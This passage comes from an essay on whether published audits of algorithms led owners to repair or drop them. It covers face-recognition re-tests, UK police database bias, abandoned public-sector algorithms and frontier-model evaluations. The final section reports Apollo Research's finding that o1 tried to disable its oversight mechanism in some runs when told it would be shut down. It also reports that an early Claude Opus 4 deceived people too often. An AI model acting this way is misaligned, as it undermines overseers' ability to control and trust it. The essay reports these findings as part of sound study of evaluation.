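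Other findings are accurate but concern the future. Leicht argues that either the results show that today's models are seriously dangerous, in which case releasing them is a scandal and evaluators should demand that it stop, or they show where the technology is heading, in which case the releases are acceptable and the dramatic language is overblown. He believed the second about the models available when he wrote. He leaves out a case that the decision model allows. The decision-maker who has read one good finding puts the chance of harm at 5.8%, nearly three times her earlier estimate. She is right to be alarmed, but because that is below her threshold of 10%, she is also right to ship, preferably with the repair that is worth making at 4%.

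Leicht's practical suggestion holds despite this objection. He wants evaluators to end each set of results with a recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release, and to say whether the results concern the tested model or its successors. Had the o1 results included this, readers could now tell whether the warnings were wrong or were about a later model.

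## Re-tests: whether named products and companies improved

Re-testing a product after publishing a bad result can show whether the fault is still there. On its own, it can't show why a fault disappeared or whether anyone changed where or how they use the product. Face recognition has a long enough record to examine all three questions. Researchers published a damaging audit in 2018, re-tested the same companies within months and tested some of them again a year later, while police forces kept using similar software that had faults of its own.

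### The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Two existing photo collections for judging such software were mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other), so a product could do badly on darker-skinned people and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament and graded their skin on a scale that dermatologists use. No product got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, but the worst error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%. Tossing a coin would have got about 50% wrong.

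The products came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which calls its version Face++. All three companies offered them as services that developers could build into their own apps, so someone misjudged by an app might not know whose software was at fault.

The researchers notified the companies through coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three companies a version of the paper that named none of them, along with the date of the public release. *The New York Times* covered the study on 9 February 2018 and linked to the published paper, which named them. IBM already had an update by the public launch, and the lead author linked to its new results. Naming competitors together also put pressure on each of them, since a company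 that did nothing would look worse once a rival had fixed its product.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 with the same photographs. They added two companies, Amazon and the small face-recognition firm Kairos.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, May 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 |
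|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM's fell from 34.7% to 17.0%, a relative reduction of about half. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women respectively, and no lighter-skinned men.

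IBM responded first but improved the least. It announced an error rate of only 3.46% on darker-skinned women, but it had rebuilt the test and counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer. A customer who ignored the less confident answers might have seen a rate close to IBM's figure, but one who used every answer would have seen about five times that rate.

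### How much of the repair was due to the audit

In August 2018 the two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, performed much as the named ones had fifteen months earlier, which suggests that being named made the difference. But the comparison isn't controlled, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in May 2017, so the August results can't show whether they had improved. Amazon misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women in August 2018. If it had misclassified 50% in May 2017, it would have improved by almost 19 points without being named, slightly more than IBM did. But its error rate may also have been 31% all along.

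The researchers had picked the first three companies partly for their market position. They added Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the original audit. The chief executive had read the finding and said that it mattered, but the company's product still misjudged more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Attention alone had evidently not been enough by then, though a small company may have needed longer.

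The companies' own announcements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and both described the kind of improvement the audit had called for. The gains were also largest for the group the audit had singled out, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Error on lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points, but the earlier versions already made almost no errors on them.

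A company could in principle have improved its score without improving its product much. The auditors hadn't released their photographs, but their paper described the collection well enough for IBM to reconstruct it, so a company could have tuned its software to the test. The scoring also left out any photograph in which the software found no face, so a product that skipped more of the difficult faces would have scored better. Nothing in the results suggests that any company did either, but a second collection of photographs would have been a useful check.

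*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports an October 2019 test of Microsoft, Amazon and a third company, Clarifai, on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 each of darker-skinned men, darker-skinned women, lighter-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. By then the follow-up had named Amazon, and Amazon had released a new version. The gap in its accuracy at guessing gender between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.5 points, compared with 31.4 in the earlier test on the parliamentary photographs.

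Amazon's change is the nearest thing in the record to a before-and-after test of being named, because the audits did not target the company at first and later did. The photographs had also changed, and pictures of famous people may be easier, or may be the sort a company has already used in training. But they weren't easy for every company, since Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points on the same faces. Together with the announcements by IBM and Microsoft, Amazon's change makes it likely that the audits caused at least some of the improvement.

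### Other tasks and other uses

Raji and colleagues also tested the same products on tasks other than guessing gender: estimating age (to within eight years), naming the celebrity, detecting a smile and finding the face in the picture.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
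| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

*Difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups, in percentage points, October 2019.*

Microsoft and Amazon had nearly closed the gap on the task for which auditors had publicly criticised them, but had gaps of about 29 points on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that an outside audit may lead companies to repair only what it tests. The data don't show that the companies failed to improve on the other tasks, though people often cite the result that way. Nobody had measured those tasks before, so the age gap might once have been worse. The celebrities' average age also differed between groups, from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned men, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent effect of race or sex could be an effect of age. The table does show that a company with an excellent score on one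 task can still treat people very unequally on another.

This matters for policing because police need software to determine whether two photographs show the same person, not whether a suspect is male or female. After Gender Shades appeared, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on that matching task. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A large relative gap has persisted even in the best software. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison tools, the best system in March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 about 358 times as often as Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That ratio compares two extreme groups, and it can be huge even when both error rates are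 tiny, so it doesn't show how many people are at risk.

Repairing a bias can also create new problems. IBM tried to add variety to its training data with Diversity in Faces, a collection that drew on photographs from Flickr. Neither the people who uploaded the photographs nor the people in them had agreed to their use in a face-recognition dataset. Raji and colleagues add that some tasks may not be worth fixing. Software that sorts everyone into male and female will misdescribe some transgender and non-binary people even if it performs equally well across skin colours, and making it fairer on one measure may help make the task itself seem acceptable.

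Others object to police use of face recognition, however accurate it is. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has long held that the technology is too dangerous, a position Guariglia (2025) sets out in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*. People who hold this view would not see a perfect re-test as a reason to resume sales.

Two companies responded in ways that made further re-tests harder. In September 2019 IBM removed face recognition from its publicly available service, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall after the follow-up audit named it. Both steps kept some outside developers from building on a flawed product, but they also shut out researchers who had been testing the products as ordinary customers. Raji and colleagues point out that business clients might still be using the products.

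### The 2020 sales moratoria

The companies kept selling to police after making these repairs. Amazon had faced pressure over such sales since 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which matched 28 of them to mug shots. Amazon disputed the test (Fortune, 2020). It continued the sales even after some of its shareholders asked it to stop, in a letter that cited Gender Shades, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited the audit in letters to federal agencies.

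In June 2020, within days of each other, IBM announced that it was leaving the face-recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft repeated that it would not allow police to use its own until the United States had a federal law governing the technology. These steps went well beyond anything the companies had done after the audits. Gender Shades was by then more than two years old, but the political setting had changed. Police in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd the month before, and protests against police violence had spread across the country.

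The sequence fits the account in which companies act when inaction becomes more damaging to them, even if the evidence stays the same. The audits still mattered. Floyd's death had nothing to do with face recognition, and protesters, investors and legislators might not have connected the two without published evidence that the software worked worst on black people. Most likely, the audits made face recognition an obvious thing to give up, and the protests affected when companies did so. No record of the companies' internal reasoning is available to test this. Amazon said publicly that it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules.

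Congress hadn't done so by the following May, when Amazon extended the suspension indefinitely without giving a reason. ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension, said the dangers were the same as a year earlier, and pointed to false arrests that had already happened.

The moratoria changed police work less than news coverage suggested. Most US police departments got their face-scanning technology from lesser-known firms, as the journalist Pisani reported when Amazon extended its moratorium. The best-known companies had the least police business to give up, and they risked the most by being associated with policing. A researcher who tracked only the companies in the original audits would therefore count one exit and two suspensions, even if nothing had changed for people in police line-ups.

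### The British police database

In the United Kingdom, both the police and the ministry that bought the software received the findings. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. Officers with a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, can use software from the company Cognitec to search the database for similar faces. A trained operator compares the results by eye and passes any likely match to an investigator, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting on it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reports about 25,000 searches a month.

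The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had early signs of bias. It upgraded the software in 2021, and its tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false matches for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups. Police documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the ministry had commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the picture showed a woman, a black person or someone aged 40 or under.

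In response to the finding of bias, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and officers see only the candidates who score above the threshold. If the software is worse at telling black women apart, two different black women will tend to get a higher score than two different white men, and officers will see more of the wrong people. A higher threshold removes many of these false candidates but also loses some correct ones. According to the council's documents, the change significantly reduced the bias.

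A month later the council reversed the order. Forces had complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that means 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000.

This is a clear example of an organisation that accepted a finding but set it aside because of the drawbacks of acting on it. Nobody at the council disputed the laboratory's result, but the documents that describe the reduction in bias also contain a complaint about a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". A count of leads doesn't include the harm to people who are misidentified.

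The police had reason to worry about lost leads, since one could mean that a rapist is never identified. At the setting then in use, the software found the right person more than 99% of the time if that person was in the database, and as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But the complaint was about the number of leads, and a setting that filters out wrong leads would be expected to reduce that number. Judging the reversal would require knowing how many of the 10,500 lost results had included the right person. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is also weak reassurance, because it does not cover people whom officers questioned and let go.

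For more than a year, almost nobody outside the police and the Home Office knew about the bias. The government's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page says that ministers heard about it in October 2024, the month of the reversal. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, was in regular contact with both the ministry and the police throughout, but its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, says that it had learned of the problem only the week before and was disappointed not to have heard sooner.

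The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025. The news site DIGIT reports that, when the person searched for wasn't in the database, the software still returned a candidate in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. These rates depend on the threshold, and neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. The Home Office's summary said that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

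Publication led the police to reissue their training and guidance, and the Home Office to ask the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the software and whether the bias had affected anyone. The Home Office had also bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, after a competition in which it tested the bidders' algorithms itself. It said the new software could run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The findings had therefore informed a purchase, which most evaluations in this field have not done. In the meantime the old software stayed in use, and the safeguard for the public was an officer's check of the results.

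### What the inspectors found in 2026

The inspectorate reported on 11 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings from coverage in *The Guardian*. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew this but didn't always make enough enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

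This bears on the Home Office's argument a year earlier that trained officers would keep the bias from affecting investigations. Officers can do that only if they know the software may be wrong. The inspectors' wording suggests that most checks worked, and "a small number of cases" is not evidence of widespread wrongful arrest. But the safeguard had gaps, and the ministry had relied on it when it kept software with a known fault in service.

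The higher threshold seems never to have come back, judging by the share of searches that return a possible match. CaraComp quotes the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is above the 56% that forces were getting before the council raised the threshold, and far above the 14% they got afterwards. The two counts may not cover exactly the same searches, so the comparison does not confirm the current setting.

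The replacement software has also been delayed. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test it in operation early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should enter service that year. The Home Office's 4 November announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), says that forces can begin to adopt it "from next year". Police will have used the old software for more than two years after their chiefs learned of the bias, or over 600,000 searches at 25,000 a month.

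Even unbiased software would leave some of the unfairness. Bot Mutiny cites figures from South Wales, where officers can use face recognition to check someone they have stopped. Ethnic-minority people made up 24% of those officers chose to check this way in 2025, but about 7% of the population. The figures don't show why officers chose them, and the people officers meet may not be representative of the population. But an audit of the algorithm would miss any bias in officers' choices, because it covers only what happens after someone has decided whose face to scan.

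### A pause in Essex and expansion elsewhere

One British force, Essex Police, did pause its use of live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. It had commissioned a study from academics at the University of Cambridge, who had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the system recognised about half of the people on its watchlist and almost never picked out someone who wasn't on it. It was better at recognising men than women, and better at recognising black participants than those from other ethnic groups. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that Essex had paused its cameras over possible problems with accuracy and bias before the regulator arrived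 to audit it.

The Essex finding seemed less serious than the one about the national database. The national database produced false matches, which put innocent people under suspicion, far more often for some groups than for others. In Essex false matches were extremely rare, but black people on the watchlist were more likely to be caught than white people on it. Even so, the Essex finding led to a pause, while the national database finding led to a change of setting that lasted a month.

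Stopping was easier for Essex, which probably explains much of the difference. Essex could park its vans and carry on with other police work, whereas every force in the country searches the national database, and investigators had come to depend on it for leads. Having commissioned its own study may also have made Essex more willing to act, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Home Office had commissioned the national test too.

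Other police forces did not follow Essex in pausing live face recognition. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it as of March 2026, and the government has since put £11 million into tripling the number of camera vans. London's Metropolitan Police decided to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The decision followed a six-month trial in Croydon in which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026).

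A trial with weaker results had little visible effect on these plans. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the cameras. That trial scanned slightly more people than the one in Croydon. The difference in arrests may come from the watchlists or the locations, and a trial in stations doesn't show how cameras would perform in a shopping street. The evidence of success in Croydon is also limited, because the Home Office cites a 10.5% fall in crime there compared with the previous year but doesn't say what happened over the same period in similar places without cameras.

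The November announcement also promises a new rule, which is the furthest level of response. Any such technology that police use will need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and a new watchdog will be able to seek a court order against a force that breaks the regulations. Ministers have not yet written the code of practice that will set the standards. The announcement does not specify an error rate or a gap between groups at which a force would have to stop using its software.

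## Case collections: which harmful algorithms were dropped

Face recognition comes from a handful of well-known suppliers, so its history may not be typical. Other researchers have compared algorithms across hospitals, schools, welfare offices and chat services. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted their owners to abandon. When the paper was written, 24 had been dropped and 16 were still in use.

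### How rare abandonment is

The 40 cases came from academic reading lists, conversations with campaigners and other experts, web searches focused on countries outside the West, and three public databases of AI incidents. The researchers picked qualifying cases that covered a range of fields and had enough public documentation to build a timeline. They stopped adding cases once new ones no longer suggested new themes.

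That is a sensible way to learn how abandonment happens, but 24 out of 40 does not show how often it happens. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched one of the same databases in October 2025 and found 91 abandoned systems among 2,109 entries, or about 4%. Their search relied on words such as "suspension" in the field for the owner's response, so it would have missed unrecorded withdrawals. Some entries concern scams or datasets, with no AI system to withdraw.

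Much of the gap between 60% and 4% probably comes from how each collection selected its cases. Suppose, for illustration, that critics attack 1,000 systems and owners drop 50. If half of the dropped systems are well documented but only 2% of the others are, someone looking for well-documented cases will find 25 dropped systems and 19 surviving ones. Neither collection can show how often a published test leads to a withdrawal, because both start from controversies, many of which began with a lawsuit or a viral post.

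### Six phases, and a chatbot that went through them in a week

Johnson and colleagues divide the path to abandonment into discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can overlap or repeat, and some cases skip one.

The chatbot Tessa was dropped unusually fast. The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, had offered it since February 2022 to people worried about eating and their bodies. In May 2023 the broadcaster NPR reported that the charity had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and intended to replace them with Tessa. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which the bot gave her advice that might trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories, and the post went viral. A vice-president of the charity accused her of lying, then deleted and retracted the comment. Two days after the post, the charity announced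 it was shutting Tessa down.

The evidence came from red-teaming by a single user, with no failure rate or comparison group, yet it ended a service that had run for 15 months. The strength of that evidence can't explain how quickly the service ended. The labour dispute had already put the charity's reliance on the bot in the news, and it would have been hard to defend both the bot and the charity's position in the dispute at once.

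"Death" covers what happens after the decision to drop an algorithm, which is often very little. Most owners never revisited the decisions their algorithms had already made, so rejected job applicants stayed rejected. One exception involved the Dutch agency for student grants, which used a risk-profiling algorithm from 2012 to 2023 that disproportionately affected students with a non-European migration background. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside audits exposed the discrimination and led to recourse for the people affected.

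### What separated fast cases from slow ones

Johnson and colleagues found seven factors that seemed to affect whether owners dropped an algorithm, and how soon.

| Factor | Sooner | Later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Who deals with it | Customers use it themselves | Officials use it on people who may not know |
| Stated purpose | The owner's reason is public, so critics can attack it | Critics have to work out what the owner gains |
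| Dependencies | It stands alone | Other systems and procedures rely on it |
| Public notice | The owner announces it before use | People find out months or years later |
| Access | Outsiders can test it | Only the owner's staff can run it |
| Visibility | Criticism reaches the press or goes viral | The owner settles complaints in private |
| Oversight | A law bans that type of system | Critics must argue from older laws in court |

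The paper reports that highly visible cases were "significantly more likely" to get a timely response. This is an impression from a thematic analysis, in which researchers read documents and sort what they find into themes, not the result of a statistical test. A test would need obscure cases for comparison, and choosing well-documented cases excluded most of them. A grave harm may also cause both the publicity and the withdrawal.

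Who deals with the algorithm may matter because it affects whether anyone complains. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can see it, save it and leave. A family flagged by a welfare algorithm deals with a social worker and may never learn that a score existed, so nobody makes the complaint that could get the algorithm dropped. Even people who notice can struggle to get an explanation. When Arkansas began using an algorithm to allocate home care, many disabled residents lost hours of help, and one of them found that nobody in the state could explain why. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later.

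Even an owner who accepts the finding is slowed when caseworkers and budgets rely on the algorithm's output, because someone has to produce that output another way before the owner can switch it off. After courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people for care, officials scrambled to set up a new process and train human assessors. Replacing a system probably gets harder the longer it runs, as the people who used to do the work move on. Johnson and colleagues therefore want owners to plan and budget for a fallback from the start.

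In 2020, British exam boards used an algorithm to grade A-levels during the pandemic, and university places depended on the results. The boards withdrew the grades within a week of announcing them, even though the students were subjects of the system rather than its customers and admissions relied on it heavily. Every student knew what the algorithm had done, and teachers' own assessments were available as a substitute. This single case suggests that ignorance of what a system has done and the lack of a fallback slow a response more than government ownership does.

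Early notice can also let a finding stop an algorithm before it harms anyone. Missouri published its plan for a new home-care algorithm in advance. Legal-aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients, and outside researchers found that a large group of residents would lose much of their care. Johnson and colleagues cite the case as an example of public notice that allowed an algorithm to be abandoned before deployment.

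### Oregon: a finding about another state's tool

Oregon's Department of Human Services looks like a clear case of press coverage leading an agency to drop an algorithm. From 2018, its hotline staff used one to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. According to the department's *Safety at Screening Report*, the tool was trained on hundreds of thousands of past reports to estimate how likely a child was to be removed from home or involved in a future investigation. In April 2022 the Associated Press published a story about racial bias in such tools. Johnson and colleagues write that the department decided to stop using its tool two weeks later, but its email to staff is dated 19 May, which makes the gap closer to three weeks.

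*Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the bias finding came from Carnegie Mellon University researchers' study of a different tool, the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that had inspired Oregon's. Oregon had changed the data its version used and added a "fairness correction" meant to address racial bias. Allegheny County called the research "hypothetical" and said that social workers could always override the score.

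It's also unclear whether the story caused Oregon's decision, hastened it or merely came before it. The stated aim in the email was to reduce disparities between families, and Ron Wyden, one of the state's US senators, had asked the department about racial bias after the story appeared. But a spokesman said that officials had long been considering a change, and that the algorithm couldn't work with their new screening method. He would not say what disparities, if any, had influenced them. The department had a replacement that many other agencies already used, which made stopping much easier. Months earlier, it had paused a second algorithm, used for deciding when foster children could go home, because the data were inadequate.

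### Epic: a repair that many hospitals had not adopted

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to warn US hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that it missed 67% of patients who developed sepsis. It identified only 7% of those who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Epic criticised the findings, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes. But in 2022 it released a rebuilt model that used different inputs and a different definition of sepsis, and that hospitals could train on their own records.

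The repair improved the model's predictions. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four health systems. On the main measure, AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13–26% of the hospital visits the new version flagged involved sepsis, up from 7–14% with the old one. About three-quarters or more of the visits it flagged were still false alarms. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

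Many patients did not benefit from the repair. Epic reported that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original version, with its published fault, and 95 were using the repaired one.

Hospitals where the old model performed well may have had a fair reason to discount Michigan's result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 between hospitals. Hospitals also had reasons to keep some kind of warning system. Federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and the alerts had become part of daily work. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals were "dependent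 on these models for clinical care".

### PredPol: dropped by some cities, sold to others

A company can keep selling a product after some customers stop using it. PredPol sold crime-prediction software to police departments, and leaked data showed that the software disproportionately targeted black, brown and poor neighbourhoods. Los Angeles let its contract lapse after years of use, and Palo Alto also dropped the company. Public-records requests then revealed that PredPol still had contracts with dozens of US cities, many of them previously undisclosed. The company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's technology. SoundThinking was still maintaining versions of the software when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

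The count of 24 abandoned products includes any that at least one customer dropped for good, such as PredPol. Chappidi and Singh are stricter and left out many systems that had continued elsewhere or come back, such as Uber's self-driving cars, which the company suspended in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running in Pittsburgh. Under their rule, some of the 24 would not count as abandoned.

### Why court rulings took years

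Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems in the 40 cases. Courts and regulators could force an unwilling owner to stop, but this took far longer, often several years. Legislators had written some of the relevant laws without algorithms in mind, so lawyers had to establish what a system did and then persuade a judge that an older rule forbade it. In Idaho, where an algorithm set care budgets for people with disabilities, it took a class action to make the algorithm public. The plaintiffs' team spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time to reach a settlement.

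Johnson and colleagues conclude that an explicit ban takes much less time than litigation. Somerville, Massachusetts, for instance, barred city employees from using face recognition before any of them had started. But the comparison favors bans, because disputes tend to reach court when an algorithm's owner has refused to concede, and a city that bans something it doesn't use has nothing to replace.

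Lawsuits also led to remedies that voluntary withdrawals rarely brought. People in Idaho whose budgets had been cut got the original amounts back. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three residents, but hundreds of others in the same position got nothing. interRAI, which had developed the algorithm, paid none of the money, so the ruling gave it little reason to change what it sold elsewhere.

### Which audits had consequences

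Unlike Johnson and colleagues, who worked backwards from controversies, Birhane and colleagues started with audits and looked for what followed. They collected 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences, and compared them with the work of selected organisations outside academia. For each group they recorded the context, the methods and any documented impact. They defined impact broadly enough that press coverage of an overlooked harm could count.

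| Auditors | What the researchers examined | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 341 papers | Often unclear; some repaired products and withdrawn datasets |
| Journalists | ProPublica and The Markup | Regulatory action, lawsuits, reforms, some abandoned systems |
| Civil society | Six organisations | Court victories, moratoria, some abandoned systems |
| Government | One UK regulator and one US standards body | Fines from the regulator; voluntary standards from the other |
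| Law firms | Three firms | Abandoned systems after one non-profit's cases; little visible from the other two |
| Companies and consultancies | Corporate reports and three consultancies | Some reforms and promises, otherwise mostly unclear |

They judged journalism the most consequential. Among other results, reporting by the two outlets helped bring about a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its tools for targeting housing advertisements.

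This ranking compares two of the best investigative outlets with a broad sample of academic papers, including many written mainly to get published. A fair test would also include ordinary newspaper stories about algorithms. Credit is hard to divide, too. The Associated Press story that preceded Oregon's decision drew on university research, and a senator followed it up, so calling the result a success for journalism would leave out the researchers and the senator.

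Johnson and colleagues call large-scale audits "highly effective", citing Gender Shades as their example, while Birhane and colleagues find that the impact of academic audits is often unclear. Both can be right, because many abandoned systems may have been audited before they were dropped, even if most audits never lead to a system being abandoned.

Birhane and colleagues put more weight on whether an audit names a specific target and says what its owner should do, which academic papers rarely did, than on the type of auditor. The word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of abstracts for audits of products, models and algorithms. Independence also matters. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, commissioned an audit and set its scope. It announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.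 *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) warns that a poor audit can lend a system credibility, and this can help keep a bad system in use.

### Reasons that owners don't announce

Few owners explained publicly why they had dropped an algorithm, and those who did often cited its harms. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and financial projections also played a part, which public documents would seldom show. Some public explanations omit the harms. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics said produced misinformation, a university spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

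To look beyond public statements, Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who build or manage AI systems. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. Technical problems, such as poor data or weak performance, were a factor in 14 of the 17 projects, and ethical concerns in only 3. In the incident database, ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 abandonments. Some difference was inevitable because incident databases collect scandals, and the survey is tiny. But most of its abandoned projects ended before deployment, so outsiders would never have seen them. Disappointing test results may therefore stop more systems than the public record suggests, mostly because the systems don't work well enough to be worth the money.

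Several of the projects used large language models, so the survey partly updates the two 2024 papers. In one, the respondent warned that a system for extracting details from leases might invent them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first" and the project went ahead. Johnson and colleagues caution that their account may not fit generative or multi-purpose systems. For those systems, some of their factors make withdrawal more likely and others make it less likely. Users of a general-purpose model see its answers and can post the bad ones within minutes, as happened with Tessa. But withdrawing the model would also break every product that other companies had built on it.

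## Frontier models: findings made before and after release

Withdrawing a general-purpose model is so disruptive that it is easiest to act on a finding before release. For the most capable models, known as frontier models, this is also when outsiders know least. The developer's staff and a few invited testers try the model first, and everyone else waits for the system card.

### Warnings published with a release

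OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 is typical of the cards that reported worrying outside results between 2023 and 2025. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs and gave it information implying that it would be shut down for doing so. In 5% of runs, o1 tried to disable the mechanism overseeing it. OpenAI published the result and released the model. The release was consistent with Apollo's view that o1 was too weak at acting on its own for such behaviour to end in catastrophe.

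In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it inside or outside the company, after finding that the model deceived people too often. Anthropic published this advice in the system card when it released a later version that May. It wrote that the deception came partly from the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, a problem its own staff had also noticed and that it believed it had largely fixed.

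Anthropic never released the version that Apollo warned about, so this can count as a case where a finding led to a fix. But Anthropic's staff had seen much the same behaviour, and they might have made the same fix without Apollo's warning.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release

Developers can also release a model to only some users. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a large increase in hacking ability in a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. According to MacRumors (2026), Anthropic restricted access because the model could exploit serious flaws as well as find them.

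A restricted release is also good publicity, because calling a product too dangerous to sell implies that it is powerful. Outside tests mostly support Anthropic's account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, reported "significant improvement on multi-step cyber-attack simulations" in a summary of its work. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

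The restriction did not last long for models of this class. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. (Three days later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.) The finding had therefore given defenders about two months. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox suggest some of them used the time well.

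### The Hugging Face breach and the August delay

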